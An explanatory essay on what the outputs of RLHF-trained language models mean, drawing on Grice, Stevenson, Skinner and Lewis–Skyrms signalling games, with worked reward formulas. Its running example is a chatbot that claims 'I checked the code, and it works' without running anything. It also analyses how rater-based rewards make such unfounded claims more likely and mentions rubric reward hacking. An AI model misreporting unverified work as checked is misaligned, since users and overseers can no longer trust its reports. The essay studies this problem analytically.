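# What the outputs of trained language models mean, and how readers attribute meaning to them

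## How outputs are trained, and three things "meaning" can refer to

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written. In later stages, they use rewards, often based on people's ratings of its answers, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the sentences a trained model produces mean anything, and those who think they do disagree about what gives them their meaning.

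Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to repair a faulty function, and the reply ends with "I checked the code, and it works." Someone who asks what this means could be asking about the English sentence, the system that produced it, or what a reader may conclude from seeing it on the screen. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

### Sentence, speaker and evidence

Sentence meaning is what the words mean under the conventions of English, once context has fixed the meaning of any words that depend on it. Here, "the code" is the function the chatbot has just rewritten. "Works" presumably means that the fault the programmer complained about is fixed, and perhaps nothing more. "I" normally refers to the speaker, but it is not obvious whether that is the trained model, the copy of it running in this conversation, or the assistant character the company designed. A competent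 reader can understand much of the sentence without deciding which. The sentence is true only if some checking was done and the code does its job.

Speaker meaning is what someone means by producing a sentence on a particular occasion. A colleague who says "I checked the code, and it works" may mean that the fault must lie in somebody else's part of the program, though the sentence itself doesn't mean that. The distinction between speaker meaning and sentence meaning owes most to the British philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates it with "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The words leave open whether the man ever did anything wrong, but a speaker who chooses them usually implies that he did. Grice took speaker meaning to be the more basic of the two and explained it by the speaker's intentions. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether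 anything in or behind the system means something by a sentence in the way the colleague does.

Indication is what an output is evidence of. A regular user may have noticed that her chatbot ends nearly every coding reply with this sentence, whether or not it has run anything. For her, the sentence indicates little more than the end of a coding reply. If another chatbot produced the sentence only after the code had passed its tests, the sentence would indicate working code, even if it were in a language that no user could read.

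In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called this last relation natural meaning and offered tests for distinguishing it from the non-natural meaning of words and signals. He compared the remark that a patient's spots mean measles with the remark that three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. One can't coherently say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. Non-natural meaning, unlike natural meaning, allows for falsehood, so the three rings can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and it is half empty.

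The other tests give the same result. We can talk about what was meant by the rings and conclude that somebody, the conductor, meant it or at least should have meant it, but nobody meant anything by the spots. We can put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but not what the spots mean. The remark about the spots can be fairly restated as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles". The sentence "the fact that the bell rang three times means that the bus is full" may well be true, but it is a different claim from the one about what three rings mean.

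The chatbot's sentence "the code works" does well on most of the tests for non-natural meaning. It can be false, and its content can be put in quotation marks. But another test requires that somebody meant something by the sentence, and it is not clear who that would be. A sceptic can grant that the English sentence means that the code works and still deny that anyone meant it on this occasion. "The fact that the chatbot wrote this means that the code works" is a claim about natural meaning, and it is false if the chatbot also writes the sentence after broken code.

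Grice's natural meaning is all or nothing, but evidence comes in degrees. During an outbreak, spots of a certain sort may be good evidence of measles even if one child who has them doesn't have the disease. "Indication" can conveniently cover this graded relation too, because chatbot users mostly need to know how much more likely the code is to work given that the sentence has appeared. That depends on how the sentence was produced, and therefore on the model's training.

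### Predicting text

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the prediction error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text or tells the model what it is about. Grindrod (2024) observes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that such a model initially has to go on the distribution of words, meaning which words occur with which others.

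After this stage, a model continues documents and is not much use for answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a pretrained model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a list of quiz questions might. Given "I checked the code," such a model assigns high probability to whatever programmers tend to write next, which probably includes "and it works." Whether the code earlier in the document works matters only so far as it helps to predict what people wrote after similar code.

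Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model now responds to a question with an answer. Lambert says early recipes used about ten thousand examples and later ones around a million.

### From comparisons to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from this fine-tuned model. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

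The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Suppose both answers repair a function in the same way, but answer A ends with "I checked the code, and it works," and answer B ends with "I haven't run this, so test it before you rely on it." The developers record only which answer the rater picked.

People cannot rate every answer that training will generate, so the developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the reward r. The assumption connecting rewards to choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

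$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88, which fits a case where 88 out of 100 raters pick A. The developers adjust the reward model to give the recorded choices as high a probability as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding ten to every reward would change no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards.

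In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this point, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers y to a request x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in the simplest case the pretrained model. Lambert notes that in practice the reference is most often the fine-tuned model, so pretraining shapes it indirectly. The distance D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. The constant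 β sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalised. Without such a penalty, optimisation tends to produce text that the reward model happens to score highly but that no reader would want, such as endless repetition or sudden changes of language. The penalty also keeps the policy's wording close to the reference model's.

This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in a line:

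$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is that distribution. The ideal outcome of RLHF is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

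Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same request, so the new odds of A against B are the old odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the reference model makes the cautious ending four times as probable as the confident one, "I checked the code, and it works", and the reward model scores the confident one higher by 2. With β = 1, the factor is e², about 7.4, and the odds of the confident ending against the cautious one rise from 1:4 to nearly 2:1. Halving β raises the factor to about 55. Doubling β lowers it to about 2.7, so the cautious ending is still more probable.

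The factor of 7.4 matches the reward model's predicted odds that raters will choose A, since 88 to 12 is about 7.4 to 1. When β is 1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than the other answer by exactly these predicted odds. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that rewards reweight answers the reference model could already give, and that the state of the code affects the result only if it affects r.

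### Where the rewards come from

The kind of feedback affects how much r depends on the state of the code. A human rater might run both answers, or might read them quickly and choose the one that sounds finished. Human ratings also cost more. Lambert puts a single comparison at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a rating from another language model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little systematic bias, while model-generated data are less noisy but more systematically biased.

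Ratings by models go back to Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. A model compares two answers against a principle from a written list, such as whether an answer is truthful, and its choices replace the raters' choices. A more recent variant uses a rubric, a list of criteria often written for the particular request. A judging model assesses the answer on each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. A rubric for coding replies could include an item on whether the reply claims tests that were never run. That would help with the sentence about the code if the judge could tell whether the tests had been run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that training pushes the model to pass the rubric as this judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended.

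Automatic checks replace the judge with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. In a published case very close to the chatbot's sentence, *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks on their own. The judging model ends its response with YES or NO. It earns +1 if it answers YES and the agent's work passes the tests, or if it answers NO and the work fails them. It earns −1 in every other case, and there is a penalty for divergence from the fine-tuned model, as in RLHF. The reward therefore depends on whether the code works, or at least whether it passes those tests. But the rule scores only the verdict, so if the response also describes a careful check, the reward is the same even if that description is invented. Applied to the chatbot's sentence, a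 reward of this kind would bear on the claim "it works" but not on the claim "I checked".

Current systems mix these kinds of feedback, and the developers of openly released models document the mixture best. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's model family, describes separate specialist models, each trained by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with rewards suited to its field. A final stage merges the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and training moves its probability for each token towards a specialist's. Lambert finds the same kind of merging in Kimi K3, in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, in GLM-5. In models like these, the last training signal is again a prediction error, measured against another model's probabilities, and the original rewards affect the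 final model indirectly, through that other model.

Less is public about the leading closed models. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for Claude, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult written policies. He also reports that companies still treat human ratings as a serious competitive advantage, so the cheaper substitutes have not replaced them. Outsiders cannot work out what share of any closed model's rewards comes from people, other models or automatic checks.

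### What a reward leaves out

All of these rewards reach the policy as a number. A rater may have preferred the confident ending because she ran the code and it worked, because the reply was shorter, or because she wanted to get on to the next comparison, and the record is the same in each case. Information about the preferences themselves can also be lost. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single reward can represent only transitive preferences. If raters favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, no assignment of numbers fits those preferences.

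If two groups of raters made the same choices on the training examples, one because it ran all the code and the other because it liked confident endings, the same training procedure would produce identical reward models and identical chatbots. Someone who holds that "it works" means whatever earned the reward has to decide whether the two chatbots mean the same thing by it, and can't settle this from their probabilities, which are the same. The same problem arises with an automatic check, because +1 is a reward for matching the tests only under a rule that people wrote, and the number doesn't contain that rule.

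We still need an account of which facts give a sign its meaning. Philosophers call such an account a metasemantics. Grindrod, following the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, warns that inspecting a system's inner workings may not settle the question, because on many theories meaning depends partly on things outside the system. The main theories appeal to quite different kinds of facts.

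The conditioning account identifies the meaning of "it works" with a learned tendency for certain states of the producer to cause the words and for the words to cause certain states in the audience. A related approach studies how signals that start out with no meaning can acquire one when rewards favour senders and receivers who coordinate on them. Some philosophers explain meaning by the model's internal states, either by their structure or by the effect for which training preserved them. Others appeal to the language community, and hold that "works" in the chatbot's reply means what it means in English because the chatbot's use of the word descends from that of the people who wrote the training text. Intention-based accounts hold that nobody means anything by the reply unless somebody intends something by it. On the interpretive view, the sentence means what it means under the best overall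 interpretation of the system, which is one that makes the system out to be mostly rational and mostly right.

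## Meaning as a conditioned tendency, and Grice's counterexamples

Training by reward makes a system more likely to produce some strings of words and less likely to produce others, so the conditioning account seems the natural place to start. Charles Leslie Stevenson, an American philosopher who worked mainly on moral language, set out its most careful version in 1944, in the third chapter of *Ethics and Language*. He wanted to understand words like "good" and "Hooray!", as well as plain statements of fact, through the psychology of the people who use them.

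### Stevenson's two tendencies

On this account, a sign has meaning when people who hear it tend to come into a certain state of mind, and people already in that state of mind tend to produce it. Someone who believes it is raining tends to say "It's raining", and those who hear her tend to believe it too. Stevenson added that both tendencies must depend on "an elaborate process of conditioning attending the use of the sign in communication", such as the years a child spends learning English.

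The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains why Stevenson treated meaning as a tendency. What goes on in people's minds when they meet a word varies enormously. "Connecticut" may get no more than a toss of the hand from a postmaster sorting letters, while it sets an old resident reminiscing. If the meaning were whatever the word caused each time, it would hardly ever be the same twice. Stevenson compared meaning to the stimulating power of coffee. How much a cup stimulates depends on how tired the drinker is and on the state of his stomach, but the power stays much the same. For Stevenson, a word's meaning is a pair of such powers, one concerning hearers and the other concerning speakers.

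In a 1937 essay collected in *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson also required the tendency to exist in everyone who speaks the language, to persist, and to be realizable more or less independently of the particular circumstances. These restrictions exclude a speaker's passing purposes from the meaning. A man who tells his neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be passing on news, dropping a hint or asking for sympathy. Stevenson called this the dynamic use of the words, and held that it can change from one occasion to the next while their meaning stays the same.

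The account explains how a noise can come to mean something, since learning can create tendencies. It treats feelings and beliefs alike, so "Hooray!" has meaning even though it describes nothing. It also allows sentences to be false. "It's raining" tends to produce the belief that it is raining, and because that belief can be false, the sentence can be too.

But the account allows for falsehood by appealing to beliefs, which it assumes are already about something. In a 1948 essay, also in *Facts and Values*, Stevenson admitted that he had found no satisfactory account of how a thought relates to its object, and said he would speak "with shameless freedom" of thoughts about things anyway. This assumption does little harm when the speakers are people, because hardly anyone doubts that people have beliefs about rain. But whether anything in a chatbot is about the code is a large part of the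 dispute.

According to Grice, the clause on conditioning was added because of groans. People in pain tend to groan, and people who hear a groan tend to conclude that somebody is in pain, yet a groan doesn't mean "I am in pain" as the English sentence does. The clause was probably meant to exclude groans on the grounds that nobody has to learn to groan.

Stevenson claimed less for his account than his critics sometimes suppose. He called it "half analysis, half analogy", which pointed towards a theory that would have to be far more complicated. Satris, in *Emotive meaning*, goes further and denies that Stevenson held any theory on which meaning consists of psychological factors. On that reading, Stevenson was discussing the psychology that goes with the use of signs, and the theory Grice attacked is partly Grice's own construction. That theory still deserves attention because it is close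 to what people mean when they say that a chatbot's words mean whatever training has made them do.

### Skinner's version

The other well-known conditioning account, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957), makes no use of beliefs. Skinner defined verbal behaviour as behaviour that is reinforced through other people. A child says "doll" in front of a doll, adults respond warmly, and in time dolls come to control the response. Skinner rejected the simpler idea that people react to a sign as they would to the thing it stands for. People don't, for example, warm their hands at the word "fire". In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, he complained that attempts to derive symbols from conditioning had shown "a very superficial analysis".

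In a 1959 review of the book in the journal *Language*, Noam Chomsky argued that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have a clear sense in the laboratory but lose it when Skinner applies them to conversation. Someone looking at a painting may say "Dutch", but she could also say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low. Skinner can always reply that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. But we learn which property only from the remark itself, so the supposed stimulus doesn't explain the remark.

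This complaint has less force against RLHF than against Skinner. In RLHF, the stimulus is the text in front of the model, the response is a string of tokens whose probability the developers can compute, and the reinforcement is the number r. But defining these terms precisely doesn't give the model an object to respond to, as Skinner's child had a doll. Text controls the chatbot's "it works", and it is an open question whether the state of the code does too. Training also raises the probability of a true sentence and of a verbal tic in exactly the same way. A strict Skinnerian may not mind, since he wants to know why people say things and can set aside what they mean. Stevenson is more useful to anyone who wants to explain meaning.

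### Grice's objections

Grice's first counterexample to the causal account in "Meaning" is about evening dress. Many men tend to put on a tail coat when they believe they are about to go to a dance, and many people who see a man putting one on conclude that he is about to go to a dance. The act therefore tends to result from the belief and to produce it in onlookers, as the causal account requires. But putting on a tail coat is only evidence that a man is about to go to a dance. It doesn't mean that he is, at least not in the way a sentence does.

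Stevenson's clause on conditioning ought to help here, but Grice replies that it is either too weak or circular. If "conditioning" requires only that people learn the response, the tail coat still counts as having meaning, because people have to learn what tail coats go with. If the conditioning has to attend the sign's use in communication, the clause may well exclude the tail coat. But then the account explains meaning in terms of communication, which itself seems to be the use of things that have meaning. Grice remarks that we might just as well say that a sign has meaning if people use it in communication, "which, though true, is not helpful".

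In his next example, telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make him believe that Jones is tall. On the bare account, "Jones is an athlete" would then partly mean that Jones is tall, which it plainly doesn't. Stevenson had seen this problem and appealed to linguistic rules. English has a permissive rule that athletes may be nontall, so the word "athlete" suggests tallness, but tallness isn't part of its meaning.

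Grice asked why English permits us to speak of nontall athletes. Presumably the phrase is permissible because it isn't meaningless, or at least breaks no rule about what the words mean, and not because it is grammatical or polite. So the rule meant to separate meaning from suggestion depends on facts about meaning, which Grice thought was the same difficulty as in the tail-coat case. He also asked why, if rules could separate the two, Stevenson hadn't used them earlier to deal with groans instead of adding the clause on conditioning.

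In Stevenson's defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he conceded that many linguistic rules remain unsettled in daily life, and that there is an undecided region between what a word means and what it suggests. The encyclopedia adds that the line he was trying to draw resembles one Grice himself later drew, between what a speaker says and what she conversationally implies. Both accepted that there is a line, but Grice argued that tendencies alone don't determine where it falls. Stevenson's concession doesn't answer this objection, because some cases are quite settled. For example, "athlete" doesn't mean "tall", even if many people infer that an athlete is tall.

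Grice's last complaint was that the account covers only what a sign means in general, and not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. When the colleague says "I checked the code, and it works" to put the blame on somebody else's part of the program, no conditioning links her words with that thought, and she may be the first person ever to use them that way. Stevenson's notion of dynamic use concerns the speaker's purpose at the time, but he introduced it to set such purposes aside, and he never said what having one consists in. Grice was sympathetic to a more radical criticism, that we have to explain the general meaning of a sign by what its users mean, or should mean, on particular occasions. He acknowledged that this was controversial. His own theory, which begins with speakers' intentions, grew out of it.

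### RLHF, clause by clause

Stevenson's account has three parts to check against a chatbot trained with RLHF: the hearer's tendency, the speaker's tendency, and the conditioning that both depend on. The example used here is the sentence "I checked the code, and it works."

The hearer's tendency is easy to find. A programmer who reads the sentence tends to believe that the code works. A wary programmer may not, but a tendency can have exceptions, just as coffee tends to keep people awake but doesn't affect everyone that way. RLHF had no part in forming the hearer's tendency, though, because readers acquired it from years of talking to other people.

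On the speaker's side, the account requires the words to come from the same state of mind that they produce in hearers, which in this case is the belief that the code works. So the model would need to contain something that at least resembles this belief and tends to produce the sentence. Stevenson thought of beliefs as complex dispositions, so he couldn't dismiss this idea merely because a model has no mental images or feelings.

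Whether the model's sentence depends on the state of the code is a separate question, and RLHF can weaken or strengthen that dependence. As an invented example, suppose the model always chooses between the confident ending and a cautious one, and that before RLHF it gives the confident ending a probability of 0.5 after working code and 0.2 after broken code. (Programmers presumably write "it works" more often when it does, and the model may have learned some of that difference.) The reward model, trained on the judgments of raters who never run the code, then scores the confident ending 2 points higher whether or not the code works. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the confident ending by about 7.4 in both cases, which raises the probabilities to about 0.88 and 0.65. The confident ending is then only about 1.4 times as likely after working code as after broken code, down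 from 2.5 times before RLHF.

A different reward can have the opposite effect. If the confident ending scores 2 points higher when the code works and 2 points lower when it doesn't, its probability becomes about 0.88 after working code and 0.03 after broken code. The same amount of conditioning has made the sentence about 27 times as likely after working code as after broken code. Something inside the model must then differ between the two cases, or its output couldn't differ. That internal difference is the best candidate for the speaker's side of Stevenson's account, though it could still be sensitivity to some surface feature that broken code usually has. Stevenson's account can't settle whether it is a belief about the code, because he left open what makes a thought about one thing and not another.

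Where the rewards ignore the code, the candidate gets weaker and something else may take its place. In the extreme case, the sentence appears whenever a coding reply is about to end. Stevenson's account still doesn't imply that the sentence means "this is the end of a coding reply", because what readers come to believe is that the code works. The state that leads the chatbot to produce the sentence doesn't match the belief the sentence produces in readers, so strictly speaking the account assigns the sentence no meaning at all.

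People who say that a chatbot's words mean only what earned the reward may be thinking of a different internal state, one that tracks how well an answer is likely to score. This proposal is weaker. Readers of "it works" don't come to believe that the answer would score well, so the model's internal state again doesn't match the reader's belief. And if such a state is behind everything the model writes, then "it works" and "Paris is the capital of France" would mean the same thing.

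Outside the model, some raters did believe that the code in front of them worked, and their belief helped make the sentence more probable later. This explains how the model came to have the tendency. But their belief was about other code, months earlier, so it can't be the state of mind that sets off the tendency today, in the way that believing it's raining sets off "It's raining".

The remaining clause, on conditioning, seems to be the one RLHF satisfies best, since the training is elaborate and works by reward. It is less clear whether this conditioning accompanies the use of the sign in communication. A child learns to say "It's raining" and to believe others who say it in the same sort of exchange, sometimes as speaker and sometimes as hearer. The chatbot and its readers have no such shared history. The raters may be telling the developers what they prefer, but nobody in the rating exercise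 needs to rely on the answer to learn about the code. When a program runs tests and assigns the rewards, nobody needs to read the sentence.

### A tail coat and an athlete for chatbots

Both of Grice's counterexamples have counterparts in trained text. The two that follow are illustrations and don't describe any particular system.

Suppose raters like answers that give examples in threes, and rewards turn this into a habit. The habit appears when the model writes as the assistant and disappears when it imitates a Victorian letter, so it depends on some internal state that goes with the assistant's role. Many readers soon take a run of threes as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the internal state counts as the model's belief that it is a machine answering a user. Then the state tends to produce the threes, the threes tend to produce the matching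 belief in readers, and both tendencies are learned. Even so, giving examples in threes doesn't mean "a machine wrote this" but only indicates it, as the tail coat indicates a dance.

A parallel to Grice's athlete example is a reply that says flatly, "The function now handles empty lists." Readers tend to conclude from the tone that somebody tested it, but the sentence doesn't mean that, because it would be true if the function handled empty lists and nobody had ever tried one. ("I checked the code", by contrast, does mean that checking was done.) A follower of Stevenson can point out that English permits "It handles empty lists, though nobody has tested it". Grice's question is then why English permits this, and the reason seems to be that the meanings of the two halves are compatible.

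RLHF makes this worse in one respect. Grice noticed that a phrase can offend against grammar, politeness or meaning, and that only the last kind of offence bears on what words mean. Speakers can often keep these apart because they tell each other "that's rude" or "that makes no sense". A rating comes with no such explanation, so bad grammar, rudeness and self-contradiction can all lower r in the same way. So the rewards don't separate Stevenson's linguistic rules from everything else that raters like and dislike.

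Raters may often prefer "it works" because they read it as English and take it to say that the code works. In that case, their ratings bear on meaning only because they already understand the sentence, and a theory of meaning has to explain that understanding. This is the circular side of Grice's dilemma. Replacing the raters with a judging model leaves a similar problem, since we would then have to explain what makes the model's verdict a verdict on what the sentence says.

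If we ignore the raters' understanding and treat each rating only as a reward, the account is no longer circular, but it counts far too many things as meaningful. The reward that made the model more likely to say "it works" also made it more likely to give examples in threes, sound confident and perhaps open with a compliment to the user. Conditioning produced all of these habits, and readers draw conclusions from all of them. So either every rewarded habit means whatever readers infer from it, or something besides the reward determines which habits have meaning.

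### The best reply, and its price

Stevenson revised the clause on conditioning in his 1948 essay, and the revised clause answers Grice's tail coat counterexample better than Grice allowed. Grice quotes only the 1944 wording. The dates may explain this, since Dale (1996) reports that Grice wrote "Meaning" for a seminar in 1948, and that his colleague P. F. Strawson had it typed and submitted it for publication years later without telling him.

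In the new version, which *Facts and Values* reprints, people must be able to change the links between a sign and what it makes them think of, and must have chosen to preserve those links because they find them useful for communication. Smoke makes us think of fire, but nobody preserves that link for the sake of communication, and nobody could change some of it. People do preserve the link between a smoke signal and what it makes them think of, because they find it useful for communication.

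This answers the tail coat counterexample fairly well. People could stop wearing tail coats to dances, but they presumably continue because hosts expect it, and would continue even if no onlooker ever inferred that they were going to a dance. The same applies to the examples in threes. That habit persisted because raters liked it, and readers' inferences about authorship played no part. By contrast, people keep saying "It's raining" at least partly because hearers learn about the weather from it.

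Grice would no doubt object to the words "useful for communication", so a causal theorist has to say what communication is without mentioning meaning. The theorist could perhaps say that a sign serves communication when its producers and its audience both keep their habits because the audience's responses suit the circumstances in which producers use it. Theories of signalling games make this idea exact. Dale quotes Strawson defending Grice's own programme against a charge of circularity in a similar way, by explaining conventions of communication at a rather basic level and letting more complicated language build on them. If that is legitimate for Grice, it's hard to see why a causal theorist can't attempt something like it.

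The athlete example is harder to answer, because people do find it useful that "athlete" calls up certain expectations, and they exploit it. In 1948 Stevenson tried to deal with such cases by further requiring that syntactical rules connect the sign with other signs. These rules included grammar and the rules that definitions and analytic statements build up. They at least give "athlete" a definition that leaves out height. But the theory still needs an account of what makes a statement analytic, and the usual one, that it is true in virtue of its meaning, relies on the notion the theory is meant to explain.

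The condition also excludes signs that most people would think have meaning. Stevenson accepted that a green traffic light merely suggests that it is safe to proceed, and that it would acquire descriptive meaning only if people stipulated a translation into words. The condition would presumably also exclude the three rings on a bus bell, which Grice used as his model of a sign that means something.

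A larger drawback is that meaning no longer consists in the tendencies themselves but depends on why they lasted. Two communities could have exactly the same tendencies to produce a sign and respond to it, and the sign could have meaning in only one of them, because only there do people keep the tendencies up for the sake of communication. Grice had suspected that no causal theory could escape his difficulties "without utterly losing its claim to rank as a theory of this type", and he was at least partly right. A causal theorist can answer that the label doesn't matter, since the explanation is still entirely causal.

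On the revised account, one phrase in a chatbot's sentence may have a meaning of its own while another doesn't, depending on how the chatbot was trained. If the rewards depended on whether the code passed its tests, then the link between "it works" and working code is part of why the words survived training, and there is some case for saying that they have a meaning of their own in the chatbot's use. If the rewards didn't depend on whether any checking took place, there is no such case for "I checked". If raters merely liked how the ending sounded, there is no such case for either phrase. Readers would need to know how the company trained the system to tell which words in the reply meant anything, and they can't find this out for the leading closed models.

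This is hard to accept as an account of what the sentence means, because anyone who reads English can understand it without knowing any of that. Stevenson's own theory can avoid the problem. He required the tendency to exist in everyone who speaks the language, so English speakers at large fix the meaning of "it works", and one oddly trained producer can't change it any more than one habitual liar can. The sentence on the screen then means that the code works, whatever the raters rewarded. But RLHF no longer helps explain what the sentence means, only why the chatbot wrote it rather than another. The causal theorist also still has to explain why the chatbot's string of tokens counts as a use of the English sentence at all.

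## How reinforcement alone can give signals meaning

A causal theorist who wants to answer Grice's charge of circularity has to show how creatures for whom nothing means anything yet could begin to communicate with signs. The best evidence that they could comes from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969).

The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a randomly chosen state of the world and picks a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players get the same payoff, and otherwise neither gets anything.

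Suppose the state is whether some code works or is broken, the signals are A and B, and the acts are to use the code or repair it. The players succeed every time if the sender sends A for working code and B for broken code, and the receiver uses the code on A and repairs it on B. They do just as well if both swap A and B. Lewis called any arrangement in which the act always fits the state a signalling system. The two systems here are equally good, so which signal goes with working code is a matter of convention.

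Lewis's players were rational agents who reasoned about each other, so they already had thoughts about the code. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012), this is partly why the game at first had little influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in natural terms. In his book *Signals* (2008, final form 2010), the American philosopher Brian Skyrms kept Lewis's game but replaced rational choice with natural selection or trial-and-error learning.

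### Two players and four urns

In the learning version, a player picks each option with a probability proportional to the rewards that option has brought so far. The sender has one urn for working code and one for broken code, and each starts with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The receiver has one urn for signal A and one for signal B, and each starts with a ball marked "use" and a ball marked "repair". On each play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. If the act is right, both players return their balls to the urns they came from and add another of the same kind. If it is wrong, they only return the balls.

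Suppose that on the first play the code works, the sender draws A and the receiver draws "use". The sender's urn for working code now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two "use" balls and one "repair". If the code works on the next play too, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 11/18, or about 0.61. If the code is broken, the chance falls to 5/12, or about 0.42, because the receiver is now more likely to use the code after seeing A. So B is already the better signal for broken code, even though the sender has never sent it. If the players succeed with broken code on that play, there is a 60% chance that they used B, so B is more likely than A to be reinforced.

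Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that these players learn to communicate. If the two states are equally likely, the proportion of successful plays approaches 1 with probability 1, and each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability 1/2. It wasn't obvious in advance that this would happen. The players could have settled into babbling, in which the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and they succeed half the time by luck. The proof follows the quantity

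$$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B} - x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$$

where x₁A is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when the sender is equally likely to send A in both states, as at the start. If state 1 is working code, the first success in the example raises Q to (2 × 1 − 1 × 1)/25, or 0.04. Argiento and colleagues show that once Q is above or below zero, the average effect of another play is to push it further the same way, until the players reach a perfect code. A small accidental preference for one code therefore tends to grow.

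The description of the urns doesn't mention meaning, belief or communication, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply. The signals also persist because the receiver's responses to them are rewarded, which isn't true of Grice's tail coat. Skyrms concludes that "all meaning is natural meaning". He accepts that Grice's distinction is real, but thinks it separates conventional from non-conventional meaning, and that natural processes such as learning create conventions.

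This kind of meaning is limited, though. Signal A goes with both working code and using the code, and nothing in the game determines whether it is a report or an instruction. Godfrey-Smith mentions the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that simple signs are both at once. The English sentence "it works" is only a report, even if people usually act on it.

### Codes with more than two states

The proof covers the simplest case. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated larger games with the same urns, running each game a thousand times with a million plays per run. He counted a run as a failure if its success rate ended below 0.8. With three states, three signals and three acts, 9.6% of runs failed. With four of each, 21.9% failed, and with eight, 59.4%.

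In the failed three-state runs, one state ended up with two signals while the other two states shared the remaining one. When the receiver got the shared signal, she could only guess between those two states, so the players succeeded about two thirds of the time overall. Neither player could do better unless the other changed too. More practice didn't help much, since 19 out of 100 four-state runs still failed after a hundred million plays.

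Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. They proved that with any number of states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to the best possible value. The players can end up with synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states). The theorem rules out only the case where a state has several signals and shares one of them with another state. Barrett's failed runs are consistent with this, because the state with two signals shares neither of them.

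Failure is more likely when the states have unequal probabilities. When two of the three states had probability 0.2 and the other 0.6, only 12 of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code, and at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 none did. Adding a spare fourth signal to the three-state game cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5% in 200 runs. Every system Barrett simulated learned to do better than chance, so he was willing to say that even the failed runs had produced a more or less effective language.

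In 1996, Skyrms claimed that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". In later simulations of natural selection in the three-state game, 4.7% of trials ended with states sharing a signal, and Skyrms admitted in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of the later book, that he had been wrong. The weaker claim that simple learning can, and often does, produce meaningful signals is well supported.

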